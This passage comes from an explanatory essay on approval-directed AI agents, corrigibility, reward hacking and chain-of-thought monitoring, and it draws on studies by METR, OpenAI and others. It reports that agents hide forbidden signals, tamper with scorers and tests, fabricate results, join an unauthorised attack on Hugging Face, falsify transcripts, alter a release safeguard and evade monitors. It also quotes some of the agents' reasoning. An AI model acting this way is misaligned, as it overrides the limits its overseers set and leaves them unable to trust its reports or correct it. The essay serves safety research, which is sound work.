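The models' behavior matched this calculation. When asked to sort a list after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. MONA agents scored lower than ordinary agents on tests the agents wrote themselves, but higher on tests the researchers had kept back.

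In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

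$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4 .$$

The ordinary agent exceeded this limit, although a monitor found almost no mentions of nationality. The agent had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in more doubtful terms and to use that tone when making its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. MONA's agent stayed at about 0.4, and the change did not affect it.

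In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent gained by mentioning nationality. The agent still hid it, which makes the earlier result more worrying for anyone who reads an agent's text to learn its beliefs. The researchers suspect that earlier training had made the model less likely to mention nationality, so encoding it in the tone was easier to learn.

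The third task took place on a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent could push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) recalculated the results for neural-network agents from the released data. With ordinary training, the agents cheated 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, they cheated 0.0 percent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also began one set of runs with an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating after training with MONA.

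The overseer in MONA's grid experiment was unusually good, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced this with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what it was supposed to do only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, about 1,500 steps compared with roughly a million in the original. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that mostly fails at a task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it.

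### Where the forecast comes from

Showing the overseer the results of an action may improve her forecasts, but if her approval depends on those results, the agent again has an incentive to influence them in ways she doesn't understand. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each rewritten application to a separate, unchanging model and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to the other model.

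An expert forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal and predict a high score without explaining why. She would then reward the signal without knowing it existed. The safest approach is to predict whether the action would help if she finished the task herself, but this rules out any plan she couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be best for her to predict how useful an action is assuming the agent will continue the task, without watching what it does.

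The method reduces performance, since it discourages moves like AlphaGo's that look bad until they succeed. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If approval equals the value an expert would get by continuing from each new position, an agent that always picks the best-rated step does at least as well as the expert. But ordinary training will generally achieve higher measured reward, and some of the difference will be real improvement that nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

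MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. An agent can tell a user what she wants to hear, or write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The overseer has to choose steps that are small enough to judge and cannot do unacceptable harm. That may be easy for a transfer between two accounts, but a loan secured on the charity's building takes only one signature, so the overseer could not divide it into harmless parts.

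### Approval now and approval on reflection

So far the overseer's judgement has meant the one she would give today. An agent could instead predict her preferences on reflection, which are what she would want after enough time, information and thought. The two can differ even when the agent predicts both correctly. Suppose the treasurer opposes any mortgage now but would favour one after ten years, because the loan would pay for a second branch that she would value highly. An agent guided by her present approval leaves the building alone, while one guided by her preferences on reflection has a reason to mortgage it and to treat her objection as an opinion she will outgrow.

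The second agent may be right, but she can't tell it apart from the sincerely mistaken agent in the off-switch game. She can check a prediction about what she would say today by giving her answer, but she has to wait to check one about what she would think in ten years, and by then the mortgage and the agent itself will have influenced her opinion.

Christiano's *Act based agents* groups approval-directed agents with others that serve a person's short-term preferences. These preferences can still concern serious matters, such as being told the truth or staying in charge of her money. Christiano acknowledged that the boundary between short-term and long-term preferences is vague. Someone who asks a machine for a chess move may have preferences about the move, keeping her bishop, winning, the respect a win would bring her research team, and living a fulfilling life. She could also have preferences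 about each step of the reasoning that produces the move. Christiano did not know at what point in this range errors become dangerous.

Christiano identified the main drawback of act-based agents as having only as much foresight as the user, who has to be close to the system's intellectual equal. He thought this requirement was less demanding than it sounds, because the user could get help from other AI systems and spend days evaluating a decision that the agent made in seconds. He also regarded act-based agents as a temporary arrangement that would serve until society had become perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

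### How well must the agent know her?

The main argument for present approval is that an agent needs only a rough idea of its overseer to act in ways she would approve of. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the term broadly to describe an agent that lets its overseer switch it off, helps her notice and correct her mistakes in building it, keeps her informed and leaves her in effective control of her resources. An approval-directed agent would do these things because she would approve of them. For example, it would turn off when she presses the button because she wants it to, not because a designer has balanced its incentives.

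The agent in the earlier example thought the treasurer was indifferent to mortgages, when a mortgage actually counted for −6. It needs that number to serve her long-term interests directly, but to act on her approval it only needs to know that a person would want to be asked before someone borrows against her building. It asks, she refuses, and its error about the number does no damage. Christiano argued that predictions like this are easy, and that a smarter agent should make them better. An agent considering an action *because* the action would mislead her should have no trouble predicting her objection.

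He also expected such an agent to improve. Even if it knows her preferences only approximately, it can tell that she would want it to know them more accurately, so it will help her to correct it and will build successors that do the same. He compared a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble leads back to the path. An agent that merely shares most of her long-term values and defers when that suits those values is more like someone on a balance beam, because a slight difference in values can turn it into her adversary.

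Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility in AI, thought that Christiano's idea of an "easy" prediction reflected a human point of view, because avoiding deception seems simple to people only when they share much background that a machine may lack. Christiano replied that working out whether someone is being misled is objectively easier than inventing a plan to mislead them. That seems right for lies the agent has planned, but it is less clear for influence that nobody planned, such as an assistant's friendly tone gradually making its user less critical.

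Yudkowsky also objected that nobody should rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for people to formalise and check. A system might learn it from examples and behave well while it is less capable than people, then take the same principle to an unforeseen extreme once it becomes much more intelligent. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape the agent's reasoning at every step, rather than be a rule the agent could later reconsider. But he granted that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to failures outside the training data and can't protect against them. This is a large concession, because his argument that smarter agents predict people better doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep acting on those predictions in new situations.

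Wei Dai, an independent researcher, objected that if agents that wait for human approval have to compete with agents that don't, their dependence on people seemed likely to make them weak in at least one crucial area. Christiano saw no reason for an approval-directed agent to be at a serious disadvantage. But small disadvantages can accumulate. If two groups start with equal wealth and one grows by 5 percent a year and the other by 6, the slower group's share falls to 43 percent after 30 years and 28 percent after a century.

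Corrigibility may also get in the way of agreements. A commenter on *Corrigibility* asked how one AI could trust another's promise if a human could always override the AI that made it. The reply was that making binding commitments is a separate problem from delegating to an AI, and that a treaty might have an AI enforcer that answers to a court. That arrangement would still require someone to design the court.

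### Two plans that look the same

The strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano proposed in 2019, gave him a reason to hope that corrigible agents could compete. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people have a similar strategy that would gain them about as much influence. People could use that strategy without knowing their ultimate values, so an agent could leave the hard questions about values to its overseer's future self, like the planner in the vault story.

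But the agent and anyone who trains it have to tell real influence from apparent influence. Suppose the charity's agent can follow Plan A or Plan A\*. Both earn 5 percent a year and produce the same monthly statements, and a treasurer who reads every contract approves of both equally. Under A, the trustees can dismiss the agent and move the money whenever they like. Under A\*, a series of individually reasonable contracts makes this gradually harder, until after fifteen years nobody can run the charity without the agent.

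The agent may well know how the plans differ, since it chose the contracts and can predict where they lead. But every question the treasurer can check has the same answer under both plans, so training on those questions won't teach an agent to prefer A. If she asks which plan serves her better in the long run, she has the same problem as with ARC's reporter, because an agent could get every prediction about next month right and still tell her whatever sounds best about year fifteen.

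In 2020 Christiano began to call information like this *inaccessible*. A person can access a fact that a model knows if she can check it herself, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right would also report it. "The diamond is in the vault" has a fair chance of meeting each condition. The belief an overseer most wants to read may be "This serves her in the long run", but it may also be the one she can least verify. It is unlikely to meet either condition, because it concerns a distant future, it depends on values she hasn't finished working out, and the plan can affect the person who would eventually judge it.

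Competition makes this worse. A rival can train an agent to increase a bank balance, because anyone can read it, but nobody knows how to train an agent to increase the trustees' real control over their charity. If agents get better at whatever people can measure, those with measurable aims gain an advantage, and the strategy-stealing assumption fails in the cases where the treasurer most needs it.

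A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that people have a similar problem, and that the most gifted may prefer mathematics to philosophy or long-term strategy partly because others can check the results. Another commenter replied that strategies eventually succeed or fail, and that people can test them in exercises beforehand. That helps when a strategy's aims are clear. An exercise could show whether A\* leaves the trustees unable to dismiss the agent, if somebody thought to check, but not whether a treasurer who had come to rely on the agent would be right to be content.

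### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents whose aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. In his example, a mother can raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds gains nothing by inflating its own estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, whereas an agent that wants a high estimate has a reason to inflate it.

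An approval-directed agent wants a high rating, so it is like the second child. Rating plans in advance doesn't solve this, because an overseer who would reject a plan to brainwash her may still approve a plan whose description misleads her. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead, since an agent can still gain by making a rater think its action will turn out well. The danger depends on how many plans the agent compares. If one plan in a million would fool the treasurer completely and get her top rating, an agent that compares a thousand plans has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. An agent that compares ten million is almost certain to find one, and will choose it.

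Christiano's main answer was that the overseer should be smarter than the process generating the plans. With help from amplification, she would then recognise most of the tricks the agent could find. This makes approval direction only as safe as the solution to informed oversight. The agent can also ask her to rate one action at a time, because a long sequence gives it more room to mislead. A plan that wins approval only by confusing its reader won't necessarily do harm when the agent carries it out, although nothing ensures that it will do good.

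He also suggested applying approval to the agent's reasoning. The agent would take each step, including each decision about what to search for, because the overseer would approve of it. She would not approve of a search for errors in her ratings, so the agent would not begin one. Alex behaves like this when he declines even to work out how he might deceive Hugh. A critic objected that this only moves the errors from plans to steps of reasoning, because the overseer can misjudge a step as easily as a plan. The objection is reasonable, but she could easily recognise a deliberate search for her mistakes, while she may be unable to recognise a plan that exploits one.

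Another way to limit the damage is to make the agent pessimistic. A commenter on *Corrigibility* proposed that an agent should score each option near the bottom of its plausible range, and lower still the more options it has searched. If the agent thinks Plan P is worth 9 give or take 4, and Plan Q is worth 7 give or take 0.5, subtracting twice the margin gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 6. But the agent's doubt has to be about what the plans are worth. An agent asked only to predict the treasurer's rating may be quite sure that she will give P a 9.

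## Coding agents that cheat and say the user would object

Approval direction assumes that an agent will drop a plan if it foresees its overseer's objection, but many coding agents do not. A coding agent writes and runs software, and another program usually scores the result. Some of these agents engage in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the task's designer did not intend. When asked, they say that the user would not have wanted it. An overseer can therefore check both the agent's results and its beliefs about the overseer's interests on the same piece of work, and compare the two.

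METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, described this pattern in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It had given models automatically scored programming and AI-research tasks. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. The program instead looked up the right answer, which the scorer had already calculated for comparison, and returned it. It also tampered with how the scorer measured time.

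o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on METR's general software tasks and in 30.4 percent on the AI-research tasks. When METR asked it after a cheat whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, it said no ten times out of ten. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the organisation put the cheating down to misalignment, because the systems knew that users did not intend it and did it anyway.

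The o3 case resembles Plan P, the fund that looks healthy although part of the money is gone. The outcome check passes it, but a check of the agent's own opinion would have stopped it. Many poor results that score well, however, involve no cheating. METR also ran an agent on a few real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. An agent may sincerely think such code is what the user wanted, so asking it about the user's intentions might not reveal the problem.

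Ten answers of "no" are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model may have learned that people who ask this question suspect something, and so accuse itself whatever it did. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 percent of its runs and admits 95 percent of its cheats. If it also accuses itself after 5 percent of honest runs, 83 percent of its admissions are correct, but if it does so after 60 percent of honest runs, only 28 percent are. To know how much to trust an admission, an overseer also has to ask the same question after honest work.

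### Telling the agent not to cheat

METR also tried changing the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
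| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The round percentages suggest that METR made 20 attempts with each wording. If so, the difference between 80 and 70 percent is two attempts, so the table gives little reason to think that any of the additions helped.

This is less surprising if the model already knew that the user would object. Suppose an agent cheats whenever

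$$g>c\,q,$$

where $g$ is the extra score it expects from cheating, $q$ is the probability it gives to the user objecting, and $c$ is how much her objection counts in its choice. Let $g$ be 1 and $c$ be 0.5. If the agent already puts $q$ at 0.95, a plain instruction can raise the right-hand side only from 0.475 to 0.5, and the agent still cheats. Better information about the user's wishes does not help when the agent gives them too little weight.

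An experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, comes close to measuring that weight. According to Rogero, they trained versions of o3 to hold particular assumptions about what users and developers want and what the grading program rewards. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, the model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its ordinary training progressed. An overseer could have read the model's belief about the user correctly, but the model was acting mainly on its belief about the grader.

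The effect of instructions varies with the model and the situation. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, and that the results were sensitive to wording.

A more recent test suggests that a clear prohibition can work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released in September 2026, includes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Astra faced difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to give it internet access by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

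In the inequality, the longer rules may have raised $q$ from a doubtful value to nearly 1, and Astra may give objections more weight than o3 did. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the Institute could not say how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were imaginary, the runs would be weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

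Astra reasoned about the limits of its task in every run of a subset that the Institute examined, yet it often went beyond them. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes recognising in its reasoning that they were automated. The off-switch game has no option quite like asking the overseer, getting no answer, and acting as though she had agreed.

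### Confessions

In December 2025 OpenAI published a method for training models to report their own violations. After answering a request, the model writes a separate *confession* listing the instructions that applied, whether it complied with each one, and any doubts. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, as judged by another model. Admitting a cheat does not lower the reward for the answer, so the model has no reason to deny cheating to protect its score.

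OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. The share of violations it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22 percent if the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, and about 9 percent if it misbehaved in half. When it failed to confess, the model may have been hiding the violation or may not have noticed it.

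The judge has to decide whether a confession is honest, and this brings back the difficulty that ARC found with its reporter. Suppose a model has cheated. Let $d$ be the chance that the judge recognises a false denial, and $m$ the chance that it wrongly rejects a true admission. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, then admitting the cheat earns $1-m$ on average and denying it earns $1-d$. Training favours admission only if

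$$d>m .$$

This is likely to hold for the cheats that METR described. If a program contains a copied answer, the judge might recognise a denial as false 60 percent of the time and reject an admission 2 percent of the time. The model then earns an average of 0.98 for admitting the cheat and 0.40 for denying it. But suppose only the model understands the flaw, and the solution looks fine to the judge. If the judge recognises a denial as false 1 percent of the time and rejects an admission 30 percent of the time, the model earns an average of 0.70 for admitting the flaw and 0.99 for denying it. Training would then teach the model to say what the judge believes.

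A developer could tell the judge to accept every admission, which makes $m$ zero. The model would then never lose by confessing, but it could also earn full marks by admitting to things it had not done.

A confession is therefore most trustworthy where the judge could have found the problem without it, but it can still save the overseer a lot of work. Unlike a denial, an admission that a particular line contains a copied answer gives her something specific to check, like the name of the plagiarised book in the library example, and she can confirm it in a minute.

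It is also unclear whether honesty in trained confessions carries over to other questions. Apollo Research tested Astra for OpenAI on a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

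### Reasoning as a second source

A model's chain of thought can reveal what it believed before anyone asked. The model writes it to get the task done, so it is less likely than a confession to be a guess at what an examiner wants to hear. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found passages in which OpenAI models under training discussed how to make a test pass without solving the problem. One of the excerpts Rogero quotes ends with "Let's hack."

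Automated monitors can search large amounts of this text. METR used one to review GPT-5's reasoning in 2025. The monitor detected many cases of cheating, and the review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

But agents do not always write plainly in their reasoning that they are cheating. In a benchmark by Thaman that Rogero cites, 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale. Thaman thought the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A monitor looking for an intention to cheat could therefore miss the episodes with no rationale and some of those with one.

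In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested how faithfully models state their reasons by putting hints to the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. METR then studied when models could use a clue without revealing it, using clues that helped them answer questions they could not otherwise have answered. If a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that it had done so.

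Both results can be right, because a model has to write out only the reasoning it can't do internally. An overseer can therefore expect to see the reasoning behind an elaborate cheat. She has less reason to expect the sentence "the user would object", because the model doesn't need that thought to carry out the cheat, so a monitor may see how an agent fooled a test without learning whether the agent thought the user would mind.

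### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

Baker and colleagues found that when developers use a monitor to penalise bad intentions in a model's reasoning during training, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average reward of 0.4 and a successful cheat earns 1. If the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning reveals an intention to cheat, cheating openly earns 0.2, which is less than honest work. But cheating without writing down the intention still earns 1. If the model can do that, training will favour it, and the overseer will see stated intentions to cheat fall without a matching fall in cheating.

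A model's reasoning can also change when no one penalises it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studied how a model reasons when its instructions conflict with what training has rewarded. For example, developers might notice that training has taught a model a bad habit and add an instruction to avoid it. The study found *motivated reasoning*, in which the model's written reasoning comes to justify the rewarded behaviour. A powerful enough model that reasoned before judging could accurately detect this in a smaller model's text, but according to the study, motivated reasoning can fool monitors.

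This is a harder problem for the belief check than a missing sentence. Unlike o3, which said that the user would object, a model that has reasoned its way to "the user would want this" passes the check, whether it believes this or only writes it. If it does believe this, training has turned an agent that knowingly cheats into a sincerely mistaken one, like the agent in the off-switch game. The overseer would then have to check the argument herself or have a stronger model check it.

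Another approach, *inoculation prompting*, changes what the agent believes is permitted by telling it during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Anthropic had found that models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Inoculation reduced this spread from cheating to other misconduct. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to act against its user when it is rewarded for forbidden cheating, but is still following instructions if it was told the cheating was allowed. Rogero notes that the method has known gaps and that researchers poorly understand why it works.

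### GPT-5.6 Sol and a score with three values

By 2026, cheating was affecting measurements of what models can do. Rogero reports that METR saw attempts to cheat in about 80 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on an early version of one set of tasks. Cursor, a coding software company, used another model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard benchmark. That model classified 63 percent of the successful solutions as the result of finding a known answer.

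Whether using a published fix is misconduct depends on what the user wants. Someone with a broken program would usually be glad the agent found one, but someone measuring the agent's ability would not. The score is the same in both cases. An agent's account of what the user wants could distinguish them, provided the agent knew which kind of user it had.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. Some of the model's submissions contained code designed to reveal hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, meaning how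 long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time, and the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheats.

| Treatment of detected cheats | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measure. Based on other evidence, it thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals. R&D World reported that OpenAI, in its own safety document for GPT-5.6, also acknowledged that the model had cheated and fabricated research results.

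METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so visible. OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, monitored its internal use of the model, and shared incidents with the evaluators. If these practices exposed ordinary cheating, they would probably also expose something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. By the same argument, METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems.

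The reason is that an overseer sees only the product of two quantities,

$$v=r\,s,$$

where $r$ is how often the agent misbehaves and $s$ is the share of its misbehaviour that she can see. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 percent of runs and she sees 90 percent of the cases, so that $v$ is 18 percent. After further training, $v$ falls to 1.8 percent. The agent may now misbehave in 2 percent of runs, as visibly as before. Or it may misbehave as often as ever while she sees only 9 percent of the cases. The fall in $v$ alone does not favour either explanation.

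METR had some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw the model reason about its test environment. METR concluded that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has since proposed a review of developers' internal incidents that would cover this question by considering whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

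OpenAI had a legal right to approve what METR published from its June access, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 did so, and around 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' motives using about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning.

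Most of the agents were trying to get a better score. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 aimed to learn about the scoring program or get access to it, 89 aimed to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents. An agent could have several aims, but in about 60 percent of cases the main one was to understand the scoring program or get access to it.

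The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the work. Agents expressed ethical doubts in their reasoning, but these very rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

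There were exceptions. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another, which was probably taking part in the hacking, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. It could evidently act on an objection, but it apparently didn't apply the same scruple to the break-in.

The agents showed more concern for each other than for the people who ran the test. Some thought it might be unfair not to share what they had found, and some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the group. In all its transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one.

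The agents had also concluded from a research paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI seems not to have set up any such check. Because the agents expected one, they tried to make the record look legitimate, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people. Still, the episode suggests that an agent will try to get past a belief check if it knows about the check and its score depends on the result.

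The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI systems they described as often unreliable. They did not have time to inspect the classifications of motives in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, did some of the analysis, and METR acknowledged that it would have been difficult to tell if the model had misled them.

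Even so, the transcripts contained the statements a belief check looks for, in plain language and before the damage was complete. To prevent harm, someone has to read such statements in time and be able to act on them. After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including training and evaluations, and set up the system to alert staff who can stop the work.

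### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

That monitoring works best when the reasoning is informative, and Astra's is less informative than its predecessor's. OpenAI measures this *monitorability* by having a second model answer questions about what the first one did. The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. OpenAI scores it with a measure called g-mean², the product of two rates:

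$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}.$$

A monitor that catches 80 percent of cheats and clears 90 percent of honest runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it never clears an honest one.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor had access to only the reasoning, and generally lower when it had access to everything. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. Most of the difference disappeared at greater lengths, but some remained. In certain tests, for instance, the researchers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change.

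The models also differed on coding tasks that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI did not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but said it was consistent with more motivated reasoning. An overseer looking for a model's beliefs about the user loses considerable evidence when the model writes "organising the code" instead of "bypassing the constraint", which is close to an admission.

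Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, and counted how often they complied. For passages of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, and Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

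That question needed only a remembered fact. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text, which is consistent with METR's finding about clues. But fewer tasks now require written reasoning. The UK institute's results suggest that the length of task a model can do without it may have grown about tenfold. As models do more without writing out their reasoning, an overseer who relies on the text can expect to see less of it.

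OpenAI's other tests indicate that Astra behaves better than Sol. The company replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with both models and used a monitor to flag serious misconduct, which it defined as acts a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. As with METR's argument about Sol, the lower count could mean that Astra behaved better or that the monitor missed more of its misconduct. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious acts, Sol committed about 81. Astra would have committed just as many if the monitor caught only 42 percent of its serious acts. At least part of the improvement is probably real, because such a large fall in detection seems unlikely. Highly destructive acts usually show in the actions themselves, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

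In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and release them from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked the release, so Astra altered the safeguard and tried again. Astra may well have believed that the user would approve, since she had asked for the release. But her employer presumably wanted the safeguard and might not have approved. Checking Astra's beliefs about what the user wanted would have missed this problem.

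OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. The longer document mentions confessions and monitoring of the model's internal activity, which includes the probes discussed earlier. OpenAI also says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises. It has not said what the limit is.

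The company stresses that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors. But in one evaluation, just telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a commentary on the results, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it.

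Some of the loss may come from models' architecture rather than their training. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between one written word and the next. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that no significant training pressure acted directly on the reasoning text. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.
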